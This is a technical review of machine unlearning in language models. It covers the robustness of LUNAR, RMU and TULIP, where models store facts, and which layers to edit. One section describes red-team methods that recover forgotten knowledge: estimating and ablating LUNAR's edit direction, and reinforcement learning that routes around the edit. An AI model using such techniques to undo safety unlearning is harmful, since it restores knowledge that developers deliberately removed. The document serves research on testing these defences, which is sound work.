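Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR against attackers with full access to the weights and report that it is robust. They edited several layers in the version they tested (three in Llama2-7B), so the results don't show how well a single-layer edit resists recovery. The table gives ROUGE-1 recall on the forgotten PISTOL contract.

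| ROUGE-1 on the forget set | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.183 |
| Edited layers skipped | 0.117 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| Unlearning vector subtracted | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Question paraphrased | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

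Skipping a layer means running the model without it, so the residual stream passes straight to the next layer. Shen and colleagues attribute the small rise in this row to isolated matching words and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Many of the other replies were nonsense. For example, when asked for a late-payment interest rate, which was 2%, Llama2-7B answered with a long string of 2s and a percent sign.

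A low score in this table doesn't mean that the facts are gone. The retrained model scores 0.34 by guessing, and every score in the Llama2-7B column is far below that, so none of these interventions restored even ordinary guessing, let alone memory of the facts. Skipping layers also removes whatever they contributed to a normal answer, and the garbled replies suggest that the test itself damaged the model.

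The subtraction test assumes that the tester knows the selected layers and the exact unlearning vector *r* at each of them. The tester subtracts *r* from the new hidden states. Shen and colleagues suggest that this fails because a refusal can come from a broad region of hidden states, while a specific fact needs a very precise hidden state. Training never moves a hidden state by exactly *r*, so the subtraction leaves an error, and even a small error may produce the wrong answer. In their test on a Llama model, a weaker version, in which the tester must estimate *r* from only the edited model and the forgotten questions, scored 0.025.

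The rounding results fit LUNAR's design, which makes large changes to a few weights. Rounding to 8 bits had no effect, and rounding to 4 bits raised the score noticeably only on the two Llama models. Shen and colleagues also report that the logit lens did not reveal the forgotten answers.

They consider one edited layer sufficient if outsiders can only send prompts, but advise developers to edit several if someone with access to the weights might skip layers. None of the tests in the table involved further training.

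### Why LUNAR's change has nearly rank one

LUNAR's loss asks for the same shift *r* on every forget-set token and for no shift on retain-set tokens, and this puts a strong constraint on how the weights change. Let *D* be the old down-projection, *D′* the new one, and *Δ* = *D′* − *D* the change. For an input *x*, the MLP's output changes by *xΔ*. If the weights fit LUNAR's targets by least squares, then

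*xΔ* = (*x*·*a*)*r*

for some fixed vector *a*. The number *x*·*a* determines how strongly the edit responds to an input, but the response is always along *r*. A matrix like *Δ*, which consists of one column multiplied by one row, has rank one. An unrestricted change to this matrix in Llama2-7B could move outputs in as many as 4,096 independent directions.

The earlier example with two-number vectors shows this. The old matrix had the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the fitted one has (0.43, 0.86) and (1, 1), and *r* was (−2, 3). Subtracting the old rows from the new ones gives

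(−0.57, 0.86) and (0, 0),

which is 0.29 times *r* and 0 times *r*, so *a* = (0.29, 0). The two forget-set prompts move by 0.57 and 1.14 times *r*, and the retain-set prompt by 0.29 times *r*. The amounts differ, but the direction is the same for all three.

A change like this can't alter anything at right angles to *r*. In the example, (3, 2) is at right angles to (−2, 3), because 3 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 0. To see how much of an output lies in that direction, multiply its first number by 3 and its second by 2, then add. (This gives the component up to a constant factor.)

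| Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Forget 1 | 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 | 3 × 1.86 + 2 × 2.71 = 11 |
| Forget 2 | 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17 | 3 × 2.71 + 2 × 4.43 = 17 |

The edit has moved both outputs, but later layers can still use the difference between 11 and 17. A real hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,095 directions in which such a difference can remain, which is plenty to hold the details of a contract.

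LUNAR trains the matrix by gradient steps and doesn't reach this solution exactly, so the change is only nearly rank one. A red-team test published in 2026 confirmed this on Llama-2-7B. The test used singular value decomposition to split the weight change into components ordered by size, and the largest component accounted for nearly all of the change.

This also makes the edit easy to find without the old weights. The forget-set prompts all shift in the same direction, so their average shifts too, while the details that distinguish one prompt from another tend to cancel out. Comparing the average for prompts the model refuses with the average for prompts it answers therefore gives a good estimate of *r*. The difference is unusually large at the edited layer, so repeating the comparison at each layer also shows where the edit is. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*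 (2026) investigates a related risk, that someone who can only send prompts might use patterns in the replies to work out which prompts LUNAR targeted.

### Removing LUNAR's main direction

The red-team author applied LUNAR at one layer of Llama-2-7B to forget a PISTOL contract. The edited model answered about 5% of the questions correctly, with one sampled answer per question. With access to both the original and the edited weights, the author removed the edit's main direction, and accuracy rose to 100%. The layers after the edit could still turn the remaining information into every forgotten answer.

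A repeat of the test used neither the original weights nor any assumption about which layer LUNAR had changed. In the comparison of averages, layer 22, the edited layer, stood out clearly from the other 31. The estimated direction was almost identical to the true one, with a cosine similarity of 0.988. Removing the estimated direction gave an accuracy of 45%, but removing different amounts of it produced garbled text or plausible but wrong answers.

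These results seem to contradict Shen and colleagues' subtraction tests, which recovered almost nothing, possibly because they subtracted a fixed amount. In the two-number example, training moved the first forget-set prompt by only 0.57 times *r*, from (3, 1) to (1.86, 2.71). Subtracting all of *r* takes it to (3.86, −0.29), well past where it started. Ablation removes whatever lies along *r*, so it doesn't require knowing how far each prompt has moved. The sensitivity to strength in the red-team test also fits Shen and colleagues' point that specific facts need precise hidden states.

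Another possible reason is the number of layers. The red-team author attacked a single-layer edit, while the subtraction scores in Shen and colleagues' table come from edits at several layers. Because the two tests differ in both respects, we can't tell from them how much of LUNAR's apparent robustness came from the extra layers.

### Going around LUNAR

The red-team author also looked for a way to recover the knowledge while leaving the edit in place. A single answer was right only about 5% of the time, but drawing 16 answers per question produced at least one correct answer for about 30% of the questions. The author used these rare successes for reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, a checker compared them with the true answer by word overlap, and training rewarded the ones that passed, making the model more likely to repeat them. After five rounds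 through the questions, single-answer accuracy had risen from 5% to 60%.

Training had mainly changed the layers before LUNAR's edit and had not reversed the edit itself. The author interprets this to mean that the earlier layers learned to pass the answer along in a form that doesn't trigger the redirection. The rank-one formula shows how this could work. The edit adds (*x*·*a*)*r* to the output, so if the earlier layers change *x* until *x*·*a* is close to zero, the edit adds almost nothing. However, the location of the changes is only weak evidence for this, because about two-thirds of the model's layers come before layer 22.

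It is also unclear how much of the rise to 0.60 is recovery. Some PISTOL questions are easy to guess, such as whether the customer or the seller pays for shipping. The checker has the right answers, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a remembered fact, and training then makes the model repeat it. The author reports no comparison with an oracle model, which would show how much a model can learn from the rewards alone. The 100% accuracy after removing the main direction is stronger evidence, since that test involved no further training.

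All these results come from one model and one synthetic dataset. The author points out that real knowledge is probably spread more widely through a model's weights than facts about invented contracts, which might make it harder to recover. The reinforcement learning test also requires a way to check answers, which someone trying to extract unknown information may not have.

The test did not include edits at several layers. The author calls this an open question and suggests that redirections stacked across layers might be much harder to bypass. The rank-one argument gives some reason to doubt this. LUNAR at three layers would make three changes, each probably close to rank one, and a scan of the layers might find all of them. But the first edit would already have altered the hidden states that reach the second and third, so an error in cancelling one edit could carry over to the next.

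## Where in a language model is a fact stored?

Editing more than one layer helps only if the fact is stored in, or can be recalled through, more than one layer. Early research placed facts in a narrow part of the network, the MLPs of the middle layers. Later work describes recall as a process that runs through many layers, each of which usually supplies only part of the answer.

### MLPs as lookup tables

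In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP (also called a feed-forward layer) works much like a lookup table. Its first weight matrix contains keys, and the down-projection contains values. For a hidden state *h*, the output is

*c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *cₙvₙ*, with *cᵢ* = *f*(*h*·*kᵢ*).

The coefficient *cᵢ* measures how well *h* matches the key *kᵢ*. In the models of that time, *f* set negative matches to zero. Each key responds to some pattern in the text, and its value raises the scores of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. A key and its value make up one neuron. Llama2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, or about 352,000 in all.

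In the LUNAR example with two-number vectors, the input *x* to the down-projection was the list of coefficients, and the rows of *D* were the values. In these terms, LUNAR and the released version of RMU change the values but not the keys.

Even in this account, a layer's output usually depends on more than one memory. Geva and colleagues compared the top token of each layer's output in a 16-layer model with the top token of each neuron in that layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from every neuron's, so it came from the sum of the neurons' outputs.

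### Causal tracing

Keys and values explain how an MLP could store facts, but not which layers store a particular fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing to find those layers. The method compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter records the probability of "Seattle" and every hidden state.
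2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its copy from the clean run.

The rise in probability from the second run to the third measures how important that hidden state is. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which hidden states matter most.

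Meng and colleagues did this for about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Restoring hidden states helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers. The first is expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the best single hidden state, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs helped far more than restoring attention outputs, though for this comparison the team restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

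A hidden state is a running sum, so restoring it at layer 15 also restores whatever layers 1 to 14 wrote at that token. A successful restoration therefore shows that the information is present by layer 15 and that later layers can use it, but not that the weights of layer 15 contain it. A variant called severed tracing separates the two more carefully. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as restoring the hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. If the restoration then stops working, it had depended on those MLPs processing the restored state.

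Meng and colleagues tried to confirm this by editing facts. Their method, ROME, rewrites one fact by changing one MLP. It worked best at the last subject token, and the new fact carried over to rephrased prompts most reliably when they edited layer 18. This shows that an edit to a middle layer can override the old answer, but the old fact could still have been stored elsewhere. Tracing also later proved to be a poor predictor of where an edit works.

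### Recall takes many layers

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) followed the information from the subject to the answer. To find out when a token matters, they prevented attention from passing information between chosen tokens over a small band of layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They describe three steps:

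- The MLPs of the early and middle layers add information about the subject to its last token. By the end of this step, the hidden state for "Needle" contains many associations, most of them irrelevant to the question.
- Information about the relation ("is in downtown") moves to the last token of the prompt.
- In later layers, attention at the last token picks out the attribute that fits the relation and copies it from the subject.

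An edit can interrupt any of these steps. RMU targets early layers, where the first step happens. If the edit spoils the subject's hidden state there, attention can't copy anything useful from it later, but the weights that do the copying remain intact. This fits the experiment by Kim and colleagues in which an oracle model decoded a transplanted hidden state.

The steps also overlap. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda examined prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Some components raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of countries in general. The model answers "Italy" because both kinds of component raise its score, although one contribution alone may be too weak to produce the answer.

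### What happens when a component is missing

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing one component from a language model often lowers the answer's score by less than that component had contributed, so recall is not a simple sum of contributions. McGrath and colleagues switched off one attention layer at a time in a model with seven billion weights while it recalled facts, and later layers changed their outputs to make up for part of the loss. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less when that token was already weaker.

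Rushing and Nanda studied the same effect, self-repair, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed single attention heads (each attention layer has many heads working in parallel) from several families of models, using ordinary text as well as facts. Later layers compensated for the removal in every family, but on average they restored only part of the head's contribution, and the amount varied widely between prompts. On some prompts they overcompensated, raising the answer's score above what it was before the removal.

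Part of the repair involves no stored knowledge. Before a model computes its final scores, it rescales the hidden state to a standard size, and Rushing and Nanda found that this alone could make up for as much as 30% of a removed head's contribution. If the final hidden state has 6 units in the direction of the answer and 8 at right angles to it, its length is √(36 + 64) = 10, so the answer's share after rescaling is 6/10 = 0.60. Removing a head that supplied one of the six units shortens the hidden state to √(25 + 64) = 9.43, so the share falls by 0.07, to 5/9.43 = 0.53. If the length had stayed at 10, the share would have fallen by 0.10, to 0.50.

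The rescaling weakens an unlearning edit that deletes something but strengthens one that, like RMU, adds a long vector.

Self-repair experiments switch off a component while the model is running and leave the weights unchanged, whereas unlearning trains the weights using a loss. If the loss depends on the model's answers, as in gradient ascent, compensation by later layers keeps the loss high, so training continues to counteract it. A loss computed at layer 7 doesn't depend on the later layers, so training doesn't counteract their compensation.

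### How many neurons does a fact need?

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths. Shone and Dunlap conclude that models distribute facts over many neurons but that researchers can still read them.

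They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. This makes distributed storage easier to understand. If layers 10 and 20 write "Italy" into the residual stream in about the same way, their contributions add up.

Other results point to a narrower location. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models from five families for neurons that respond to one entity, such as a person, across many prompts. It found candidates in the early layers of all seven. The evidence was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B. For many of the entities tested, activating the matching neuron at a meaningless placeholder token let the model recall facts about the entity, while activating the wrong neuron did not. The neurons also responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six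 models.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps in answering a question. For example, one set maps a city to its state as a step towards naming the state capital, and changing these neurons changes the answer.

These findings are compatible with distributed storage if the early neuron identifies the entity and later neurons supply the facts about it. Activating the early neuron would then retrieve facts stored in the later ones. Deleting it might stop the model from answering any ordinary question about a person, but anyone who could activate the later neurons by another route would still be able to recover the facts.

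### Reaching a fact indirectly

An unlearned model may fail to name Tom Cruise's nationality and still name the continent his country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* and present a benchmark to measure how common such leaks are. They took single facts from MQuAKE, a dataset based on Wikidata, and from the Harry Potter books, and used GPT-4o to combine them into questions that depend on a forgotten fact without stating it. For example, Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe, so the question asks on which continent he held citizenship and must not mention France.

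They wrote questions with six logical structures and tested three models on them after unlearning with six methods. They define forget quality as the percentage of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, so 100 means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly. The table gives forget quality for Llama-3.1-8B under three of the methods. The third method, task vectors, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

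| Question | What the model must do | Gradient ascent | Task vectors | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | State the fact | 72.0 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Chain | Link two facts | 82.8 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| General rule | Apply a rule to a case | 76.7 | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| Alias | Answer under another name | 69.1 | 39.8 | 81.6 |
| Shared feature | Combine several conditions | 74.7 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| Elimination | Rule out the alternatives | 33.3 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
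| Backward inference | Reason from a false consequence | 88.6 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

The same edit can remove most of the accuracy on one type of question and very little on another. Indirect questions can lose more accuracy than direct ones. Across the 18 combinations of model and method, unlearning removed more accuracy from chain questions than from direct ones in 8 cases and less in 10. A chain question is vulnerable because it fails if either of its two facts is damaged.

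A clearer pattern appeared when Qian and colleagues tried to recover the answers. They used three tests: sampling answers at random instead of taking the likeliest one, rounding the weights, and repeating key words from the question. The recovery rate is the share of lost answers that came back. These are averages over all six methods and three models, with RMU on Llama-3.1-8B for comparison:

| Recovery rate (%) | All: direct | All: multi-hop | RMU: direct | RMU: multi-hop |
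|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 46.2 | 50.6 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Rounded weights | 52.9 | 56.5 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| Repeated key words | 36.6 | 39.7 | 59.2 | 59.6 |

Recovery was higher for multi-hop questions in 40 of the 54 comparisons, lower in 12 and equal in 2. Seven of these 14 exceptions involve one method, which shifts attention away from important words. The average difference was small, at less than four percentage points.

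Lucky guesses could explain some of the recovery, since the recovery rate isn't corrected for them. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that guesses at random is more likely to answer "Europe" correctly than "France". An elimination question also narrows the possible answers.

Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning suppresses the direct route to a fact and leaves a deeper network of relations in place. The suppression is well supported, but the scores alone don't show that a deeper network remains, because an indirect question may reach the same weights without triggering the edit. RMU is triggered by keywords, so a question that omits a keyword can avoid it even if the model stores the fact only once.

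A better argument for several storage sites is that a model runs its layers in order. A model asked for the capital of Texas can look up "Texas" in its first layers. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas must first work out that the state is Texas, and by then those early layers have already run. It must find the capital in later layers, so either those layers also contain the association or an earlier layer wrote it into the residual stream in advance. If the later layers also contain it, an edit to the early layers could remove the direct answer and leave the indirect one.

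### Redundancy, division and shared use

A fact can be "distributed" in several ways, each with different consequences for an edit. With redundancy, several layers each hold enough to produce the fact. With division, each layer holds a part, and the model needs most of the parts to answer. With shared use, the weights that hold the fact also serve other knowledge, which can occur alongside either redundancy or division.

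A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever three layers together contribute at least 5 units of support. Under redundancy each layer contributes 6 units, and under division each contributes 2. Editing a layer removes its entire contribution.

| Layers edited | Support left under redundancy | Support left under division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 (answers) | 6 (answers) |
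| One | 12 (answers) | 4 (fails) |
| Two | 6 (answers) | 2 (fails) |
| Three | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) |

If several layers hold redundant copies of a fact, editing one layer has no visible effect. The developer must find every copy, and anyone who later restores one recovers the fact. If the fact is instead divided across layers, one edit makes the model fail an ordinary test, so the unlearning appears to have worked. But the model is only one unit short of recalling the fact, and a helpful prompt or a little fine-tuning might supply that unit. The second and third edits would not change the test result, but they would raise the shortfall from one unit to five.

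Suppose each layer also serves other knowledge, so a developer can remove only half of its contribution without doing too much damage. If the fact is divided among three layers, halving all three contributions leaves 3 units, which is less than the 4 left by erasing one layer completely. Mild changes in many layers can therefore remove more than a drastic change in one. If the layers hold redundant copies of the fact, the same mild changes leave 9 units, and the model still answers.

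These predictions apply to edits that delete content. RMU and LUNAR mostly leave the content in place and add something to the residual stream that prevents later layers from using it. This can block any number of copies written by earlier layers at once, so a single-layer edit can work even on a widely distributed fact. Removing the obstruction should then make all the copies usable again at the same time, which is roughly what Łucki and colleagues observed with RMU.

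The evidence that a fact is divided across a model is better than the evidence that the model stores several full copies of it. Having to switch off many neurons before a fact disappears fits both possibilities, because in each case the total contribution has to fall below some threshold. Keeping a single contribution and removing the rest is a more informative test. Chughtai and colleagues found that individual mechanisms can be too weak on their own, which favours division. Self-repair provides some backup, but it is too partial and unreliable to count as a second copy.

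In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that separate sets of neurons, which they call "degenerate knowledge neurons", can each store the same fact while also helping to store others. If this is common, a developer who wants to remove a fact has to find several sets, and deleting any of them will do some damage to other facts.

Facts almost certainly share neurons, because a model that knows more facts than it has neurons can't give each fact its own. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to answers on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Deleting this neuron to remove knowledge about hacking would also weaken an answer about the Bible. Sharing is usually less of a problem than in this example, since they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts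 at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer.

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) examined a whole middle layer and found that few neurons belonged to a single topic or language. Most contributed to many, and topics differed in the combination of neurons they activated. An edit that targets a combination could therefore, in principle, spare the other uses of each neuron, which would be lost if the neurons were deleted.

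Meng and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to insert new facts into GPT-J. The model learned every new fact, but then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of test prompts about neighbouring subjects. Some of this was due to overtraining, since more careful editing methods did much less damage to those answers.

Shared use may also help explain why Łucki and colleagues could restore hazardous knowledge by training on ten harmless examples. If harmless and hazardous knowledge depend on the same weights, training that repairs one will tend to repair the other. With RMU, though, the training may just have taught the model to stop adding the random vector.

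### Are benchmark facts typical?

Most research on storage concerns facts that appear many times in pretraining, a model's original training on a huge collection of text. TOFU and PISTOL instead add invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning. The Colosseum appears in thousands of contexts during pretraining, while the contracts of Empblq LLC appear only in a handful of question-answer pairs during fine-tuning. Facts added this way may therefore occupy fewer layers or have fewer routes leading to them.

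There is little direct evidence of where a language model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. This reuse suggests that fine-tuned material is not stored in a separate part of the model. But their fine-tuning experiments concerned behaviours, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and a new behaviour may need less storage than a set of new facts.

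*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that how a model learns a fact affects how well it can unlearn it. Unlearning worked better when the model had learned from several paraphrases of the same description. Removing a single fact was hard when the model had learned it as part of a longer passage. The first result is surprising because more varied exposure would seem to make a fact harder to remove. One possible explanation is that paraphrases teach a model the fact itself, while a single wording teaches it a string of text that unlearning on questions only partly affects.

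For single-layer edits, the origin of the knowledge has so far made little visible difference to recovery. Removing LUNAR's main direction brought back an invented contract, and ablating RMU's directions brought back biology that Zephyr had learned in pretraining. Both edits had left the stored knowledge largely intact, so neither result shows how hard it would have been to delete. A benchmark of invented facts could well overstate the success of a method designed to delete them, if the model has fewer routes to those facts than to real ones.

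## Does it matter which layer is edited?

A model may recall a fact through many layers and still have one layer where an edit works best. If so, choosing the right layer could matter more than editing many. Causal tracing seemed to offer a way to choose, and Meng and colleagues used it to pick the layer for their editing method, ROME.

### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model knew and ran causal tracing on each one, restoring only MLP outputs. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. If *p* is the probability of the false answer before the edit and *p′* the probability after it, the rewrite score is

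(*p′* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

Tracing results barely predicted how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's trace strength and its rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), although it should be positive if tracing finds the best place to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

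This comparison is a slightly unfair test of tracing. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably the gap between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But on a harder measure, how well the new answer carried over to paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

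Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the right answer, which is closer to unlearning. They used two methods that change one layer and two that change five. Tracing added at most 0.3 percentage points to the explained variation in rewrite scores for either kind.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered over five or ten others. The paper says, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is convenient for someone who wants to change an answer, but in unlearning, a successful edit is no evidence that it reached the place where the model stores the fact. The study did not test whether the old answers could come back.

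### Later layers need a stronger push

RMU is much more sensitive to its target layer than ROME. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with every target layer from 3 to 31, keeping the random target vector's length *c* at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but was ineffective from layer 11 onwards.

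This happens because hidden states are longer at later layers. At the early layers, hidden states for the forget set were shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them towards the target. At the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5. Their length did not change during training, and the forget loss did not converge.

If a hidden state has length 3 at an early layer and 30 at a late one (illustrative numbers), adding a vector of length 6.5 at right angles turns the early state by about 65 degrees and the late one by about 12. To match the target exactly at the late layer, the three updated layers would have to cancel almost everything that earlier layers had added to the hidden state.

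The solution, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the hidden state. If ‖*h*‖ is the length of the old hidden state and *u* the random direction, the new target is

*β*·‖*h*‖·*u*.

Dang and colleagues used *β* = 5 for their reported results. With that value, the target has length 15 for the short hidden state in the example and 150 for the long one. Developers also no longer need to search for a new *c* at each layer.

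At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU. It also did slightly more damage to general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 55.0% instead of 56.8%. The table gives results for three other models at selected target layers. Each cell gives WMDP biology accuracy, then MMLU, both in percent.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
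|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 |
| 15 | 27.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 60.9 | 25.4 / 44.9 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |
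| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Early layers still tend to work best, and layer 31 fails on all three models even with the longer target. But the results are too erratic to show where the models store biology knowledge. On Yi-6B, the edit worked at layer 7, failed at layer 8 and worked again at layer 9 (26.2%). Each run updates the target layer and the two before it, so neighbouring runs share two of their three updated layers. It isn't plausible that the runs at layers 7 and 9 could reach the knowledge but the run at layer 8 couldn't. More likely, the same training settings happened to suit some layers and not others.

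The retain set made a bigger difference than the layer. Dang and colleagues repeated the Zephyr experiment using ordinary biology and computing texts as the retain set instead of Wikipedia articles. Biology accuracy then stayed at 62% or higher for 26 of the 29 target layers. It fell below 30% at layers 6 and 10, but the MMLU score also fell to about 30%, so the model had lost most of its general knowledge too.

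All these scores are on ordinary questions right after unlearning. Dang and colleagues also argue mathematically that a random target disrupts automated jailbreak searches, but Łucki and colleagues later got around this obstacle on RMU. There was no relearning test, so we don't know whether an edit at layer 15 is harder to undo than one at layer 7.

### Where an answer takes shape

Kim and colleagues argue that no single layer suits a whole forget set. Their evidence is the transplant experiment from the first section, in which an oracle model given a single hidden state produced answers it had never learned, so that hidden state must have contained the missing information. Causal tracing can't show this, because the model that receives the restored hidden state already knows the fact, and its later layers may supply part of the answer.

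Kim and colleagues divide the model's work into formation, in which it builds the answer into the hidden state, and readout, in which the remaining layers turn that state into a token. The boundary is the earliest layer from which the transplant works at every later layer as well. In symbols, if *hₖ* is the trained model's hidden state at layer *k* and *t* the forgotten token, the boundary is

*ℓ\** = the smallest *ℓ* such that the oracle produces *t* from *hₖ* for every *k* ≥ *ℓ*.

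The boundary is the layer from which transplants work consistently. If they work at layer 14, fail at layer 15 and work from layer 16 onwards, the boundary is layer 16, since the success at layer 14 was probably noise. Kim and colleagues measured the boundary for the 39% of forget-set tokens that the oracle got wrong on its own, and found that it varied widely between inputs. A fixed target layer will therefore come before the boundary for some answers and after it for others.

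TULIP has to estimate the boundary without an oracle, because a developer who had one could deploy it instead. It applies the logit lens to the original model and takes the boundary to be the earliest layer from which the forgotten token stays ranked first. Kim and colleagues compared the logit lens with two more elaborate lenses that require training, and it was the best of the three at telling layers before the true boundary from layers after it.

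TULIP then trains the model so that the hidden state at the estimated boundary no longer points towards the forgotten token. Let *n* be that hidden state after the model's final rescaling step and *w* the unembedding's vector for the token. The token's logit-lens score is *n*·*w*, and the forget loss is the squared cosine similarity between the two vectors:

(*n*·*w* / (‖*n*‖ ‖*w*‖))².

For example, if *n* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), the score is 3, the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the loss is 0.36. If training moves *n* to (0, 5), the score and the loss both become zero, and the model can still use the second direction to produce another token. A retain term keeps hidden states for the retain set close to their old values at every layer.

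This loss doesn't favor any particular replacement answer, and the edited model often makes one up, as the oracle does. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi (Hina Ameen in TOFU), the oracle and the TULIP model both answered "Anaya Jehangir". The RMU model still gave the right name, and the LUNAR model replied that the name was not provided. TULIP also uses a different direction for each forgotten token, so there may be no single shared vector to cancel, unlike with RMU and LUNAR. But Kim and colleagues did not test directional ablation.

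### Does choosing a layer for each input help?

Kim and colleagues measure success on TOFU with forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the oracle. The test is based on the probability each model assigns to wrong answers, relative to the right one. A value near 1 means the test detects little or no difference between the models, and a value near 0 means they clearly differ. Forget quality doesn't measure the share of facts forgotten, so 0.8 is not twice as much forgetting as 0.4.

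In tests of unlearning 10 of the 200 authors from Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP scored 0.89 on average over three runs, compared with 0.54 for LUNAR and 0.14 for RMU. LUNAR's scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41. In a test of unlearning 20 authors from a smaller Llama model, LUNAR scored higher than TULIP, 0.37 to 0.16.

One experiment tested whether the choice of layer mattered by applying TULIP's loss at the same layer for every input, trying layers throughout the model. Forget quality was best near the second-to-last layer but never matched the version that chooses a layer for each input. A second experiment moved the loss a few layers before or after each input's estimated boundary, and both changes lowered forget quality. The proposed explanation is that later layers can rebuild the answer if the loss is applied too early, while a loss applied too late also changes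 layers the model needs for readout. Both comparisons come from a single run.

The experiment shows where to apply the loss, but it can't show that changing a few well-chosen layers is enough. TULIP's loss also changes the layers before the one where it is applied. The best fixed layer is near the end of the network, so applying the loss there can change almost every layer. The per-input version can also change many layers over the whole forget set.

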